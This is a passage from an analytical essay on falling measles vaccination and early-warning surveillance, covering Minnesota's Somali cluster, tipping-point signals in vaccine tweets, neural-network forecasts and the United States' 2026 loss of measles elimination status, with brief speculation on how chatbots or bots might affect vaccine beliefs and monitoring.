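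A short list chosen in advance keeps false alarms down, but it will miss some clusters. Minnesota had reported 203 measles cases in 2026 by 19 November, its most since 1990, and 177 were in rural Todd County (Zurek, 2026, *Minnesota measles cases hit 36-year high as U.S. loses elimination status*). Officials there blame distrust of government and fears about vaccine safety (MPR News, 2026, *In Todd County, vaccine skepticism fuels measles surge*). Monitoring only the Somali figures would have given no warning of this outbreak. It is sensible to check county figures as well, which Minnesota now publishes along with figures by race and ethnicity. The race and ethnicity categories need to be narrow because the label "Black", as McDill notes, combines Somali children with African American and Liberian children, whose vaccination coverage is much higher.

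Monitoring can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In MPR News' *One year in, Minneapolis clinic puts community at the center of healthcare* (2026), the clinic's founder explained that volunteer clinicians making home visits during the immigration crackdown avoided using GPS for fear of harming their patients. The founder also described the "dehumanization of the Somali community" that autumn. Under those conditions, a health database sorted by national origin is a risk to the families in it, and a headline about Somali vaccination rates may add to the hostility. Parents who fear either may stop going to clinics, which would lower vaccination coverage and make the data less reliable.

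Health departments can reduce these risks by not sharing individual records with other agencies and by showing results to community leaders before publishing them. Collecting the data is also easier to justify when the community gets something in return. In Minnesota, that might have meant earlier help with autism, which parents were asking about.

### What a cluster would be for AI influence

The fall from 92% to 42% ended years before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots had no part in it. But an average would hide a chatbot's effect on a small group in the same way. If an AI product reaches 2% of parents and raises the share of them who doubt a vaccine by 10 percentage points, the national figure rises by 0.2 points, which no ordinary poll would detect.

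A dangerous measles cluster needs both a shared influence and close contact between the people influenced. Users of one AI product share an influence, but they may be scattered across the country, so their unvaccinated children would seldom meet. Users of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, may be unusually open to influence, but they may be scattered too. That would limit harms that depend on contact, but not harms such as people giving up a medicine they need.

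A chatbot that gave worse answers about MMR in Somali than in English would come closer to the Minnesota case. The parents who read those answers would often live near one another and use the same child care centres, and they would repeat the answers to relatives who had never used the chatbot. English speakers make up so much of the total that the problem would hardly change an average over all users. Anyone testing chatbots or polling their users should therefore decide beforehand to report results by language as well as by product, and collect enough answers in languages with fewer users to detect a change.

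## California before the Disneyland outbreak: tipping-point signals in online posts

Vaccination records show a belief shift only after parents have acted on it, and estimating R from outbreak sizes requires outbreaks. People write about vaccines online every day, so their posts might give an earlier warning. Pananos, Bury and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior*, using the measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in California in December 2014. They looked at how the number of posts fluctuated, because in theory a population's opinions become less stable before they collapse.

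The outbreak was small, with 125 cases in 42 days, according to the doctoral thesis *Heterogeneity and homophily in coupled behavior-disease dynamics* (He, 2025). MMR uptake among California's kindergartners had been falling since 2010, and in many Los Angeles schools it was between 70% and 90%. After the outbreak, statewide uptake rose from 92.5% by about two percentage points in a year. The recovery began before California's ban on non-medical exemptions took effect.

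### A model of opinion and infection

Pananos and colleagues used a model with three changing quantities. S is the share of people susceptible to measles, I is the share infected, and x is the share who favour the vaccine. The model assumes that everyone who favours the vaccine has their children vaccinated, so x is also vaccine uptake.

dS/dt = μ(1 − x) − μS − βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI − μI

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)[−ω + I + δ(2x − 1)]

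The first equation describes how the susceptible share changes. The birth rate, μ, equals the death rate. Newborns whose parents refuse the vaccine add μ(1 − x) each year, deaths remove μS, and infections remove βSI, where β measures how easily measles spreads. In the second equation, newly infected people join the infected group and leave it by recovering (γI) or dying (μI).

The third equation covers opinion. Parents compare their choice with other people's at a rate κ, and may switch if the other choice looks better. The factor x(1 − x) is largest when opinion is evenly split and zero when everyone agrees, since nobody can then meet a person with the opposite view. The bracket sets the direction of change:

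- ω is the relative vaccine risk, meaning how dangerous people think the vaccine is compared with measles. It pushes support down.
- I pushes support up, because people want protection when measles is spreading.
- δ is the strength of social norms. The term δ(2x − 1) is positive when most people favour the vaccine and negative when most oppose it, so it reinforces whichever view is more common.

Suppose there is no measles and nearly everyone favours the vaccine. Then I is 0, 2x − 1 is close to 1, and the bracket is roughly δ − ω. A small group of doubters shrinks as long as δ is larger than ω, but grows once ω exceeds δ. Its growth weakens the norm in favour of vaccination, so support for the vaccine falls faster.

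A large enough shock can cause a collapse even earlier. With no measles, the bracket is zero at x = (1 + ω/δ)/2. If ω is 80% of δ, this boundary is at 90% uptake. Uptake recovers from a drop to 92%, but if it drops to 88% it keeps falling until measles returns. As ω approaches δ, the boundary rises towards 100% and the safe range disappears.

Vaccine uptake does not necessarily recover when measles returns. Pananos and colleagues chose δ = 0.0005 to study the worst case, a fall from full uptake to none. With their R0 of 16 and nobody vaccinated, about 0.07% of people would be infected at any time, too few for the fear of measles to outweigh the other two terms. With other values, uptake settles between full and none.

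This tipping point, where support for the vaccine stops recovering from small setbacks, is different from the herd immunity threshold. In the model, which assumes the vaccine works perfectly, R exceeds 1 once long-run uptake is below 1 − 1/16, or 93.75%. A population can lose herd immunity without reaching the tipping point.

### Critical slowing down

As a system approaches a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, even though its average state may hardly have changed. This is called critical slowing down. Similarly, a nudged marble rolls back to the bottom of a shallow bowl more slowly than it would in a steep one, and repeated random nudges make it wander further from the centre.

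In the model, a small group of doubters shrinks at a rate of κ(δ − ω) a year, which falls to zero at the tipping point. Three statistics can reveal the slowdown:

- **Variance** is the average squared distance from the mean. It grows because disturbances pile up before earlier ones have faded.
- **Lag-1 autocorrelation** is the correlation between each value and the one before it. It rises because a system that recovers slowly stays close to where it just was.
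- **The coefficient of variation** is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It measures fluctuations relative to the usual level, which helps when the total number of posts is growing.

The table uses the values Pananos and colleagues chose, with κ at 1,000 a year. It assumes small random shocks of constant size and ignores the 100% limit on uptake. Under those assumptions, the variance is proportional to 1/(δ − ω), and the autocorrelation between values a year apart is e^(−κ(δ − ω)).

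| ω as a share of δ | Time for half of a disturbance to fade | Variance, compared with ω = 0 | Autocorrelation over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.4 years | 1× | 0.61 |
| 50% | 2.8 years | 2× | 0.78 |
| 80% | 6.9 years | 5× | 0.90 |
| 90% | 13.9 years | 10× | 0.95 |

These signals are useful for surveillance because they appear while average vaccine uptake still looks healthy. An official who watched only the average would see nothing unusual until late.

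### What rose before the outbreak

Pananos and colleagues collected tweets about measles and vaccination from March 2011 to October 2016. The smallest set had 27,906 tweets with GPS coordinates in the United States. Three paid online workers classified each of these tweets as pro-vaccine, anti-vaccine or other, and all three agreed on 58% of them. A program trained on tweets classified in the same way then labelled about two million more from users whose profiles gave an American location, including about 273,000 from California. Roughly four in five of the tweets that the program labelled pro-vaccine or anti-vaccine matched the human label.

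The researchers removed the slow trend from the daily counts before computing variance and autocorrelation. They also cut the surge of posts between 22 January and 14 February 2015 so that it would not dominate the results. They then calculated each indicator over a moving window and checked whether it tended to rise or fall over time.

| Tweets | Variance before the outbreak | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Coefficient of variation |
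|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-vaccine, California | rose | rose | rose |
| Pro-vaccine, US profile location | rose | did not rise | rose |
| Pro-vaccine, US GPS | rose | rose | did not rise |
| Anti-vaccine, California | rose | did not rise | fell |
| Anti-vaccine, US profile location | rose | did not rise | fell |
| Anti-vaccine, US GPS | rose | rose | fell |

California's pro-vaccine tweets fitted the theory best. All three indicators started to climb several years before the outbreak and fell after it, which Pananos and colleagues interpret as the population approaching a tipping point and then moving away from it. Variance changed as expected in every data set. Google searches for "measles" and "MMR" from 2011 to 2015 generally showed the same rise and fall, more strongly in California than nationally.

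Autocorrelation was much less reliable. It rose in only half of the tweet data sets, and when the researchers counted pro-vaccine tweets by week instead of by day, it fell or showed no trend. They suggest this is because people forget online news too quickly, often within a day. The falling coefficient of variation among anti-vaccine tweets surprised them, but their model gave the same result in 59% of runs. As doubters become more common, their average number grows faster than the fluctuations, so the coefficient falls.

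The expected pattern was also often missing in the model. In 500 runs where ω rose to the tipping point and then retreated, the variance of pro-vaccine sentiment rose and fell as expected in 66% of runs, its autocorrelation in 63%, and its coefficient of variation in 67%. If each half of a run were equally likely to trend up or down by chance, about a quarter of runs would show this pattern. The indicators therefore carry information, but they missed about a third of cases even though the simulation followed the theory exactly.

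Two checks support the researchers' interpretation. When they simulated outbreaks far from the tipping point, the indicators stayed flat, so in the model, an outbreak alone does not produce the pattern. Growth in the number of Twitter users also explains the pattern poorly, because it would not make the indicators fall after February 2015.

News from elsewhere is harder to rule out. An Ohio outbreak that began in March 2014 had 383 cases, three times as many as California's, and people everywhere could have tweeted about it. Those tweets cannot explain a rise that began years earlier, but they could have strengthened its later part.

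### Choosing a case because something happened there

Pananos and colleagues studied California because it had an outbreak. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, explain why choosing a case this way is risky. They simulated systems that sometimes tipped purely by chance and analysed only the ones that had tipped. Common warning indicators gave more false positives in this selected group. A system that tips by chance may have had unusually large fluctuations just beforehand, which can look like a loss of stability.

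The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the probability of the evidence if a suspect is guilty with the probability of guilt given the evidence. Here, the mistake would be to conclude that most populations with rising variance are near a tipping point because most populations near a tipping point show rising variance. To find out how often the warning is false, researchers have to follow populations that do not cross a tipping point, as the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* recommends.

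Another problem with California as a test case is that it never tipped. Vaccine uptake fell modestly and then recovered, so no later collapse confirmed that the state had come close to a tipping point. The main evidence that it did is the indicators themselves.

Some systems produce the signals without having a tipping point. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always do so. For example, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports that variability in financial markets rose before every known crash it covered, but that seven other strong rises were not followed by a crash. It found no critical slowing down before the crashes. Rising variance, the most consistent result in the tweets, can therefore have causes other than an approaching tipping point.

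### When the push is too fast

Early warning signals can also fail to appear before a real change. Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, calculated ten indicators for 27 European countries as the reproduction number climbed back above 1 in 2020. In theory, nearly all the indicators should have risen. Across all the countries, there were 22 significant rises and 61 falls. No country had more than three significant rises, and Germany had one rise and six falls.

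Case numbers were still falling from the first wave when R started to increase again, and this fall swamped the small fluctuations that the indicators are supposed to measure. In simulations by Dablander and colleagues, variance and autocorrelation rose as expected when R stayed low for 200 days between waves. When it stayed low for only 50 days, both fell at first, and autocorrelation never recovered. They conclude that the theory applies only when the outside push is slow compared with the system's recovery.

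California may not meet that condition. In the simulations that Pananos and colleagues compared with the tweets, ω took 50 years to reach the tipping point, and they calculated the indicators over 20-year windows. The real decline took about four years. With their values, a disturbance takes 1.4 years to fade by half even when ω is zero, and much longer near the tipping point, so opinion would have had little time to settle. But their value of κ is only a rough estimate. If it were ten times higher, the same recovery would take about seven weeks and the condition would be easier to meet. The tweets resemble the model in the direction of most trends and in which indicators changed most, but this does not establish that the same process operated on a much shorter timescale.

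### Neural networks trained on simulated collapses

*Forecasting infectious disease outbreak risks from vaccine sentiments on social media* (He and Bauch, 2025) tries to improve on the standard indicators with neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. Real collapses in vaccine support are far too rare to train such a program, so the paper uses simulated ones. The simulation separates social media users from everyone else, and people mostly copy others in their own group. It also allows for occasional enormous jumps in the number of posts, like those a celebrity can cause.

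They trained two types of neural network, LSTM and ResNet, on 20,000 simulated series of 500 daily post counts. Half of the series ended just before support for the vaccine collapsed. In the other half, ω stayed slightly below the tipping point. According to He's thesis, LSTM recognised 99% of the simulated series that were heading for a collapse and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. ResNet recognised 76% and wrongly flagged 3%.

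Both networks did better than variance, and autocorrelation of the post counts did worse than guessing. *Deep Learning for Disease Outbreak Prediction* (2025) reports that an earlier, more general network did poorly on simulated infectious diseases, so training on a suitable model seems to matter.

The networks then analysed real pro-vaccine tweets from before four outbreaks. Their estimated probability of a collapse rose clearly before the outbreaks in California (2014–15), New York (2018–19) and Washington State (2018–19). For British Columbia, which had an outbreak of 331 cases in 2014, ResNet's estimate stayed at zero, while LSTM's reached about 55% and then dropped back to zero.

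He and Bauch also looked at places without large outbreaks, which improves on studying California alone. They chose Singapore, Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, where measles vaccination is mandatory and where they report very few cases from 2014 to 2018. Both networks gave low probabilities there. The University of Waterloo's *Predicting disease outbreaks using social media* calls these regions "comparable areas" and quotes Bauch as saying that the method gave a much longer lead time than ordinary statistics. Bauch hopes to turn it into a tool for public health officials.

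The comparison is weaker than that description suggests. Brazil had a large measles outbreak in 2018, so it is a poor example of a place without one. The researchers also collected only English tweets, which are a small part of the discussion in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil. All four countries had few tweets, and so did British Columbia, where the networks failed to detect the outbreak. The results would look much the same if the networks were responding only to how much people in a place tweet about measles. A fairer test would use American states with as many tweets as California and no outbreak.

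It is also unclear what counts as a correct prediction. The networks were trained to recognise a coming collapse in support for vaccination, but He and Bauch tested them against measles outbreaks, which can happen without such a collapse. The New York outbreak was in Orthodox Jewish communities, according to a report that He and Bauch cite. Tweets from a whole state would be a poor measure of opinion in those communities, for the same reason that the fall among Somali children was not visible in Minnesota's average.

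### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a health agency monitors 1,000 regions and 50 of them (5%) are near a tipping point. The indicator detects 66% of those 50, the rate from the variance results in the model of Pananos and colleagues, and gives a false alarm in 30% of the other regions. The 5% and 30% are invented for illustration.

The agency would receive 33 correct alarms (66% of 50) and 285 false ones (30% of 950), so only about one in ten of the 318 alarms would be right. It would also miss the other 17 regions in danger.

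The share is low mostly because the danger is rare. The same arithmetic affects medical research. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* gives an example in which a positive result has a 26% chance of being false if the hypothesis had a 50% chance of being true beforehand. If the hypothesis had only a 10% chance of being true, the chance of a false positive result rises to 76%.

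A stricter alarm gives fewer false positives but usually misses more real cases. For example, *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports that a loose threshold gave warnings up to 16 days ahead, but with more than 50% false positives. A stricter threshold cut false positives to about 10% and detected up to 65% of real collapses. The next table applies several published error rates to the same invented 5%.

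| Method | Dangerous regions detected | False alarms among safe regions | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 66% | 30% | 10% |
| Stricter threshold, population collapse | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| LSTM, simulated posts | 99% | 16% | 25% |
| ResNet, simulated posts | 76% | 3% | 57% |

ResNet does best here because it rarely flags a safe region, though it misses many more dangerous regions than LSTM does. But the neural networks' results come from simulated data that closely resembled the training examples, and real posts are likely to be harder to classify.

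A weak alarm can still be useful if the response takes little effort. In the illustration, an alarm raises the estimated probability that a region is in danger from 5% to 10%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 2.5%. That could justify checking school vaccination records sooner in flagged regions, but not announcing that vaccine support there is about to collapse. Officials also gain little by waiting for several indicators to agree, because indicators calculated from the same posts tend to be wrong in the same cases.

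### Two limits for detecting AI influence

AI could cause a harmful fall in vaccination without any tipping point in opinion. Suppose that supporters of the vaccine turn against it at a rate a, and doubters return at a rate b, regardless of what other people think. Then

dx/dt = b(1 − x) − ax,

and support settles at b/(a + b). With a at 0.05 and b at 0.95 a year, that is 95%. If a steady stream of misleading chatbot answers doubled a to 0.10, support would settle at 90.5%. If coverage in the whole population eventually matched those levels, then with an R0 of 12 and a vaccine that is 97% effective, R would go from 0.94 to about 1.5.

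In this example, opinion recovers from disturbances at a rate of a + b, which increases from 1.00 to 1.05 per year, so autocorrelation would fall slightly while the population lost herd immunity. Critical slowing down can warn of a collapse that feeds on itself, as when social norms turn against vaccination. To detect a gradual decline, an agency has to measure the average level of belief or coverage.

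The second limit is that AI programs can write the posts. Both sets of tweets end before ChatGPT existed, and the data were noisy even then. He notes that viral posts from celebrities can distort the usual indicators and that reposted news reports caused sudden jumps. Automated accounts could also distort the indicators, deliberately or by accident. For example, a bot campaign that posts in bursts would raise the variance even if it changed no parent's mind.

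Bots could also hide a real change. If people write 100 posts a day on average, with a standard deviation of 30, the coefficient of variation is 0.30. Adding 200 automated posts every day leaves the standard deviation at 30 but raises the mean to 300, so the coefficient drops to 0.10. An analyst would have to remove the automated posts first, which becomes harder the more they resemble human ones.

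Conversations with chatbots are private. A parent who asks a chatbot about MMR instead of searching Google does not appear in the search data, and may never post about the answer.

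## The United States from 2019 to 2026: a decline recorded as it happened

In the United States, routine school records showed vaccination falling year after year, well before measles returned. Each year, states report how many kindergartners, who are about five years old, have had their vaccines, and the CDC publishes the results. In the 2019–20 school year, 95.2% of kindergartners had the required MMR doses. By 2025–26, 92.4% did, according to Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026).

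Most of the decline came early, with coverage already down to 92.7% in 2023–24. CBS News' *Vaccination rates among kindergarteners fall as exemptions rise to all-time high* gives 92.5% for 2024–25. With about 3.7 million children in each year's kindergarten class, even a change of a tenth of a point is larger than chance would produce, but it could come from a change in how one large state collects its records, since methods differ between states.

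Coverage was below 95% in all but 11 states in 2025–26. A study led by Johns Hopkins University compared coverage in 2,066 counties in 33 states before the pandemic and in 2022–24, and found that it had fallen in 78% of the counties (Pfeiffer, 2026, *US loses measles elimination status*).

CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated 2026) counts about 280,000 kindergartners in 2025–26 without proof of a complete MMR series. Some have had one dose, which gives most of the protection, and others have had both but lack the paperwork. News reports often overstate the danger by describing all these children as unprotected.

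### From West Texas to most of the country

The United States nearly lost its measles elimination status in 2019. By early October the CDC had confirmed 1,249 cases, the most since 1992, and most came from large, related outbreaks in New York. The American Hospital Association's *US retains measles elimination status* (2019) quotes the health secretary, Alex Azar, calling the outbreaks "an alarming reminder". Health workers ended the New York outbreaks in time to keep that status, and the country had fewer than 300 cases in 2024.

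The next large outbreak began in West Texas in January 2025. CIDRAP's *US 'highly likely' to lose measles elimination status this fall, analysis warns* (2026) traces it to two imported cases. The Texas Department of State Health Services' final count was 762 cases, with 99 people hospitalized and two children dead. Large outbreaks followed in Utah, Arizona and South Carolina. South Carolina's infected nearly 1,000 people in six months, and The Nation's Health reports that vaccination rates in one city's schools there were as low as 90%. Only about 2% of the South Carolina patients were known to have had both doses.

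| Year | Confirmed US cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | under 300 | not given |
| 2025 | 2,288 | 3 |
| 2026, to mid-November | 5,412 | 10 |

The 2026 figures come from ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026), which also reports 48 outbreaks that year and an earlier average of about 180 cases a year.

Imported cases had fallen to 10% of the total in 2025 and 6% in early 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Call it what it is* (2026). These shares allow a rough estimate of R, like the one Jansen and colleagues made for Britain. An average chain has 1/(1 − R) cases, one of them imported, so the imported share is 1 − R. R was therefore about 0.90 in 2025 and 0.94 in early 2026. These estimates are too high if officials missed some imported cases. They also describe spread despite health workers' efforts to stop it.

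### The twelve-month rule

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the WHO's regional office, decides whether a country in the Americas has eliminated measles. A country loses that status when the same strain has spread there without a break for 12 months. PAHO's *Measles elimination status in the United States and Mexico* (2026) dates the U.S. outbreaks from 20 January 2025, so the country would lose its status if one chain of infection had lasted until 20 January 2026.

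Investigators can't tell that from case counts, because a country with four large outbreaks in a row may have had one continuous chain of infection or four separate importations, and only a continuous chain breaks the rule. They can try to trace who infected whom, but they miss cases, so they also compare the viruses' genes. Measles viruses pick up mutations as they spread, so two viruses with almost identical genomes probably have a recent common ancestor.

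All four large outbreaks involved a strain called D8-9171, but that strain also circulated in Canada and Mexico, so a traveller could have brought it in again. According to KFF Health News, CDC scientists therefore sequenced whole genomes, about 16,000 genetic letters each, to see whether the American viruses were more closely related to one another than to foreign ones. If they were, the virus had probably spread from state to state.

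PAHO planned to review the evidence in April 2026 but moved the review to November. American officials had asked for the delay, and the Washington Examiner's *US requests international health agency to delay measles review meeting* (2026) quotes a government spokesman as saying they needed time to gather adequate data. PAHO explained the move differently in its *Update on the review of measles elimination status* (2026), saying that holding the review at the regular annual meeting would simplify the process. Jennifer Nuzzo, director of the Pandemic Center at Brown University, thought the argument over genetics was a distraction from stopping the outbreaks, according to Healthbeat's *As U.S. is poised to lose measles-free status* (2026).

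On 10 November, Political Wire's *The U.S. Has Lost Its Measles-Elimination Status* (2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that genetic analysis had found measles endemic again. PAHO's expert commission met from 10 to 13 November and concluded that the same genotype and lineage had circulated for at least 12 months in the United States, Mexico and Bolivia. Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) reports that PAHO's director, Jarbas Barbosa, accepted the commission's advice to withdraw all three countries' status. On 17 November, PAHO (2026) attributed the losses to the region's measles resurgence and called on countries to close their vaccination gaps.

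Canada had lost its status a year earlier. PAHO (2025) announced on 10 November 2025 that measles was endemic there again, so the Americas as a whole also lost their measles-free status. Canada had 5,436 cases that year, more than twice the US total, in a much smaller population. But by November 2026 it had stopped the transmission that led to the loss, according to Barbosa's remarks in 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026). The United States can regain its status in the same way, by stopping the spread for 12 months.

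The status is almost useless as a warning because no one can withdraw it until after a year of continuous spread, and in the American case the decision took another ten months.

### Why the fall in coverage hardly moved national immunity

A fall of 2.8 points in a class of about 3.7 million leaves some 100,000 more children without complete vaccination. That is a lot of children, but the country has about 340 million people, and a kindergarten class makes up only about 1.1% of them. If the vaccine is 97% effective and none of the 100,000 has had a dose, immunity across all ages falls by

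2.8 × 0.011 × 0.97 = 0.03 percentage points.

With an R0 of 12 and even mixing, that raises the national R by less than 0.004.

The effect builds up with each new class. Even if all six classes after 2019–20 had fallen short by the full 2.8 points, national immunity would have dropped by less than 0.2 points, and R would have risen by about 0.02. After 20 such classes, R would have risen by about 0.07. Children below school age add to the effect, but not enough to change the conclusion.

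The change is much larger among kindergartners. If they met only one another, with the same R0, R would rise from 0.92 at 95.2% coverage to 1.24 at 92.4%. But they also meet siblings, parents and teachers, most of whom are immune, so the true change lies between this estimate and the smaller one.

By this arithmetic, the six-year fall in the national average is unlikely to explain the outbreaks of 2025 and 2026 on its own. Clusters like the one in Minnesota must have contributed a great deal, and many of them formed before 2019. New York's outbreaks happened while national coverage was about 95%. The recent decline added susceptible children to a country that already had dangerous clusters, but the national figure doesn't show how many it added to each one.

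### Two forecasts

Researchers had been modelling a return of measles for years. In *Public Health and Economic Consequences of Vaccine Hesitancy for Measles in the United States* (2017), Lo and Hotez used county vaccination coverage to simulate outbreaks among children aged 2 to 11. They estimated that a 5% fall in MMR coverage would triple yearly cases in that age group and cost the public sector an extra $2.1 million a year. Coverage has since fallen by less than that, while total cases in 2025 were about 13 times the earlier average. The comparison is loose, because their estimate left out infants, teenagers and adults, and a single year can be far above average. But they correctly anticipated that a small fall in coverage could cause a disproportionate rise in cases.

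Kiang, Bubar and colleagues, including Lo and Hotez, looked much further ahead in *Modeling Reemergence of Vaccine-Eliminated Infectious Diseases Under Declining Vaccination in the US*, published in *JAMA* in April 2025, three months after the Texas outbreak began. Their model covers the 50 states and the District of Columbia, each with its own population, existing immunity and risk of imported infection. Imported cases either die out or spread, while newborns join the population and are vaccinated at the scenario's rate. The researchers based current vaccination rates on data from 2004 to 2023 and ran each scenario many times, simulating 25 years in each run.

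| Childhood vaccination, compared with current rates | Measles cases over 25 years | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% higher | 5,800 | 3,100 to 19,400 |
| Unchanged | 851,300 | 381,300 to 1.3 million |
| 10% lower | 11.1 million | 10.1 to 12.1 million |
| 50% lower | 51.2 million | 49.7 to 52.5 million |

Measles is an example of a threshold harm. In the simulations, current vaccination rates led to almost 150 times as many cases as slightly higher rates did. At current rates, measles became endemic again in 83% of the simulations, after 20.9 years on average. If vaccination halved, it became endemic again in about five years.

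The model leaves out reactive vaccination, the extra doses that parents seek and health departments offer once an outbreak starts. In Minnesota, weekly doses more than tripled during the 2017 outbreak, so this omission probably makes the long-run totals too high. Modeling whole states tends to make the totals too low, because a state average hides the clusters where outbreaks start. The vaccination data also end before the latest declines.

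### Was 21 years wrong?

The United States lost its elimination status 19 months after the *JAMA* paper appeared, but this does not show that the model was wrong by two decades, because PAHO and the model use different definitions. PAHO's criterion is whether one lineage has lasted 12 months. In the model, measles is endemic once it has re-established itself in the simulated population, and lineages are not simulated.

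A chain can last a year even when R is below 1 and measles cannot sustain itself. Suppose that each round of infection takes 12 days, so that a year is about 30 rounds, and that the number of people each case infects follows a geometric distribution, as in the British outbreak calculation. The probability that one imported case starts a chain lasting at least n rounds is then

Rⁿ(1 − R) / (1 − Rⁿ⁺¹).

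The table sets n at 30 and assumes 200 imported cases a year, a little under a tenth of the cases in 2025.

| R | Chance that one imported case starts a year-long chain | Chance that at least one of 200 does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.02% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 0.4% | 59% |
| 0.94 | 1.1% | 89% |

If R were at the levels that the imported share suggests, a country would probably lose its elimination status within a couple of years, even though measles was still dying out on average. The real R varied enormously between communities, so these percentages are only a guide, but they show why a country could lose its status long before measles became endemic in the model.

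Case numbers are a fairer comparison, though still a limited one. The country recorded about 7,700 measles cases from January 2025 to mid-November 2026, more than the central forecast for 25 years with vaccination 5% higher. That is under 1% of the 851,300 cases forecast with unchanged vaccination, but most of those would come late, after measles had become endemic. Two years of data are therefore too little to show whether that forecast is too high or too low. If the United States stops its outbreaks as Canada did, the 21-year estimate will remain untested.

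### What lowered coverage

Officials and researchers have proposed several causes for the fall in coverage, and the dates rule some of them out as the main one.

Pandemic disruption is the least disputed cause. The CDC and other health organisations include it in their joint statement on the loss of elimination status. But children are due their first MMR dose at 12 to 15 months, and nearly everyone who started kindergarten by autumn 2023 was due it before the pandemic. Coverage had already dropped 2.5 points by that autumn. Missed appointments could still have lowered coverage if children missed the second dose, due between ages four and six, or if schools didn't receive their vaccination paperwork. If coverage fell mainly for these reasons, many of the children not counted as covered have had one dose, and immunity has fallen less than coverage.

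The best-documented cause is the rise in exemptions, which let a child attend school without a required vaccine. The share of kindergartners with an exemption rose from 3.6% in 2024–25 to 4.2%, about 155,000 children, in 2025–26. Education Week (2026) notes that this was the fourth record in a row. Medical exemptions have not increased since 2019–20, so the whole rise comes from parents' religious or personal objections.

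Yet MMR coverage fell by only 0.1 points in the year that exemptions rose by 0.6 points. If every exempt child lacked MMR, the share of children with neither an exemption nor complete MMR records fell from 3.9% to 3.4%. Some parents who would previously have left the form blank may have asked for an exemption instead. A rise in exemptions can therefore overstate a change in beliefs.

Access also matters. *Conscientious vaccination exemptions in kindergarten to eighth-grade children across Texas schools* cites national survey data from before the current outbreaks showing that about three quarters of children unvaccinated against measles had missed the vaccine for reasons other than their parents' views on it. The 2025–26 data partly fit this, since at least 125,000 of the 280,000 children without MMR records had no exemption.

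Falling trust and misinformation are plausible causes, but the evidence for them is weaker. The CDC cites survey research in which trust in doctors and hospitals fell between 2020 and 2024, as coverage also fell. The pandemic could have caused both trends, and the comparison does not show that the people who lost trust were the ones who skipped the vaccine. Ronald Nahass, president of the Infectious Diseases Society of America, told The Nation's Health that misinformation was one of the biggest drivers. This is an expert's judgement, and nobody has measured how much of the decline misinformation caused.

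Many critics blame Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who founded an anti-vaccine organisation before taking office. KTVZ reports that Hawaii's governor, Josh Green, a doctor, called the spread of measles "public health malpractice". Kennedy took office in February 2025, when the children in the 2024–25 figures were already in school, so federal messages during his term cannot explain 2.7 of the 2.8 points, although his earlier campaigning could have contributed. The 2025–26 jump in exemptions does fit the timing, and federal messages may have a larger effect on children who have not yet reached kindergarten.

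The dates also limit how much chatbots could have contributed to the decline. Children in the 2025–26 class were due their first dose by about November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chatbots could have influenced late first doses, second doses or exemptions, but no study has shown that they did, and the explanations above don't depend on them.

### What let the outbreaks spread

Low vaccination coverage makes an outbreak possible, and a slow response lets it grow. Budget cuts and federal delays mainly affected the response. KFF Health News found that the Trump administration impeded the CDC's help to West Texas in the first critical weeks and slowed the release of emergency money, according to Healthbeat. *The US Long Treated Measles as a Preventable Tragedy* (Maxmen, 2026) describes the president's second term as marred by misinformation and by actions that stifled public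 health. CIDRAP's commentary adds that state and local health departments lost federal money and staff just when they had more cases to investigate.

The government disputes that it neglected the measles surge. HealthDay's *Top CDC official says measles surge is the cost of doing business* (2026) reports that the CDC later sent vaccines, testing help and information to affected areas, though the remark in the headline indicates the agency's tone that January. In November the CDC's director, Erica Schwartz, said that vaccination, not the elimination designation, protects Americans, and pointed to about $100 million for state and local health departments since August. The health department says that Kennedy and Schwartz continue to recommend MMR. PAHO's director also praised the American response.

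Some of the government's claims are hard to reconcile with the case reports. The CDC listed Wisconsin among the states where it had helped bring outbreaks under control, but on the same day ABC News listed Wisconsin among the states with many ongoing cases.

To measure how much a faster response would have helped, researchers would need to compare similar outbreaks that received help at different speeds. The outbreaks at two Minnesota child care centres in 2017 are a small example and suggest that days can matter. Nobody has made that comparison for the national epidemic.

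### A public warning with a weak response

This was mostly a failure to act on a signal everyone could see. *The state of the antivaccine movement in the United States*, published in 2018, had already found that states with more non-medical exemptions tended to have lower MMR coverage. The near miss came in 2019. After that, the CDC published lower coverage figures almost every year, free and broken down by state. The $100 million came 19 months after the Texas outbreak began.

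The warning was easy to ignore. In 2024 coverage had been below 93% for a school year and there were still fewer than 300 cases, so anyone who argued for unpopular measures had little harm to point to. Nobody could tell from the national figure where the next outbreak would start. States, rather than the federal government, also set school vaccine requirements, and in most of them tightening the rules means a fight in the legislature.

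Reminders and catch-up clinics could have reached many of the children who were only missing a dose or a record, but they would do less for children whose parents have chosen an exemption. Exemptions now exceed 5% in 24 states. Unless some of the exempt children have had MMR anyway, those states cannot reach 95% coverage until parents change their minds or the law changes.

Kumar and Lo (2026) argue in *Re-emergence of vaccine-preventable diseases in the post-elimination era* for concentrating policy on the places at greatest risk. That seems the better use of limited money, and it can begin before the causes of the decline are settled. Health departments would need current vaccination coverage figures for counties and schools, and staff to act on them.

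## Vaccine-sceptical posts on Facebook: adding up many small effects

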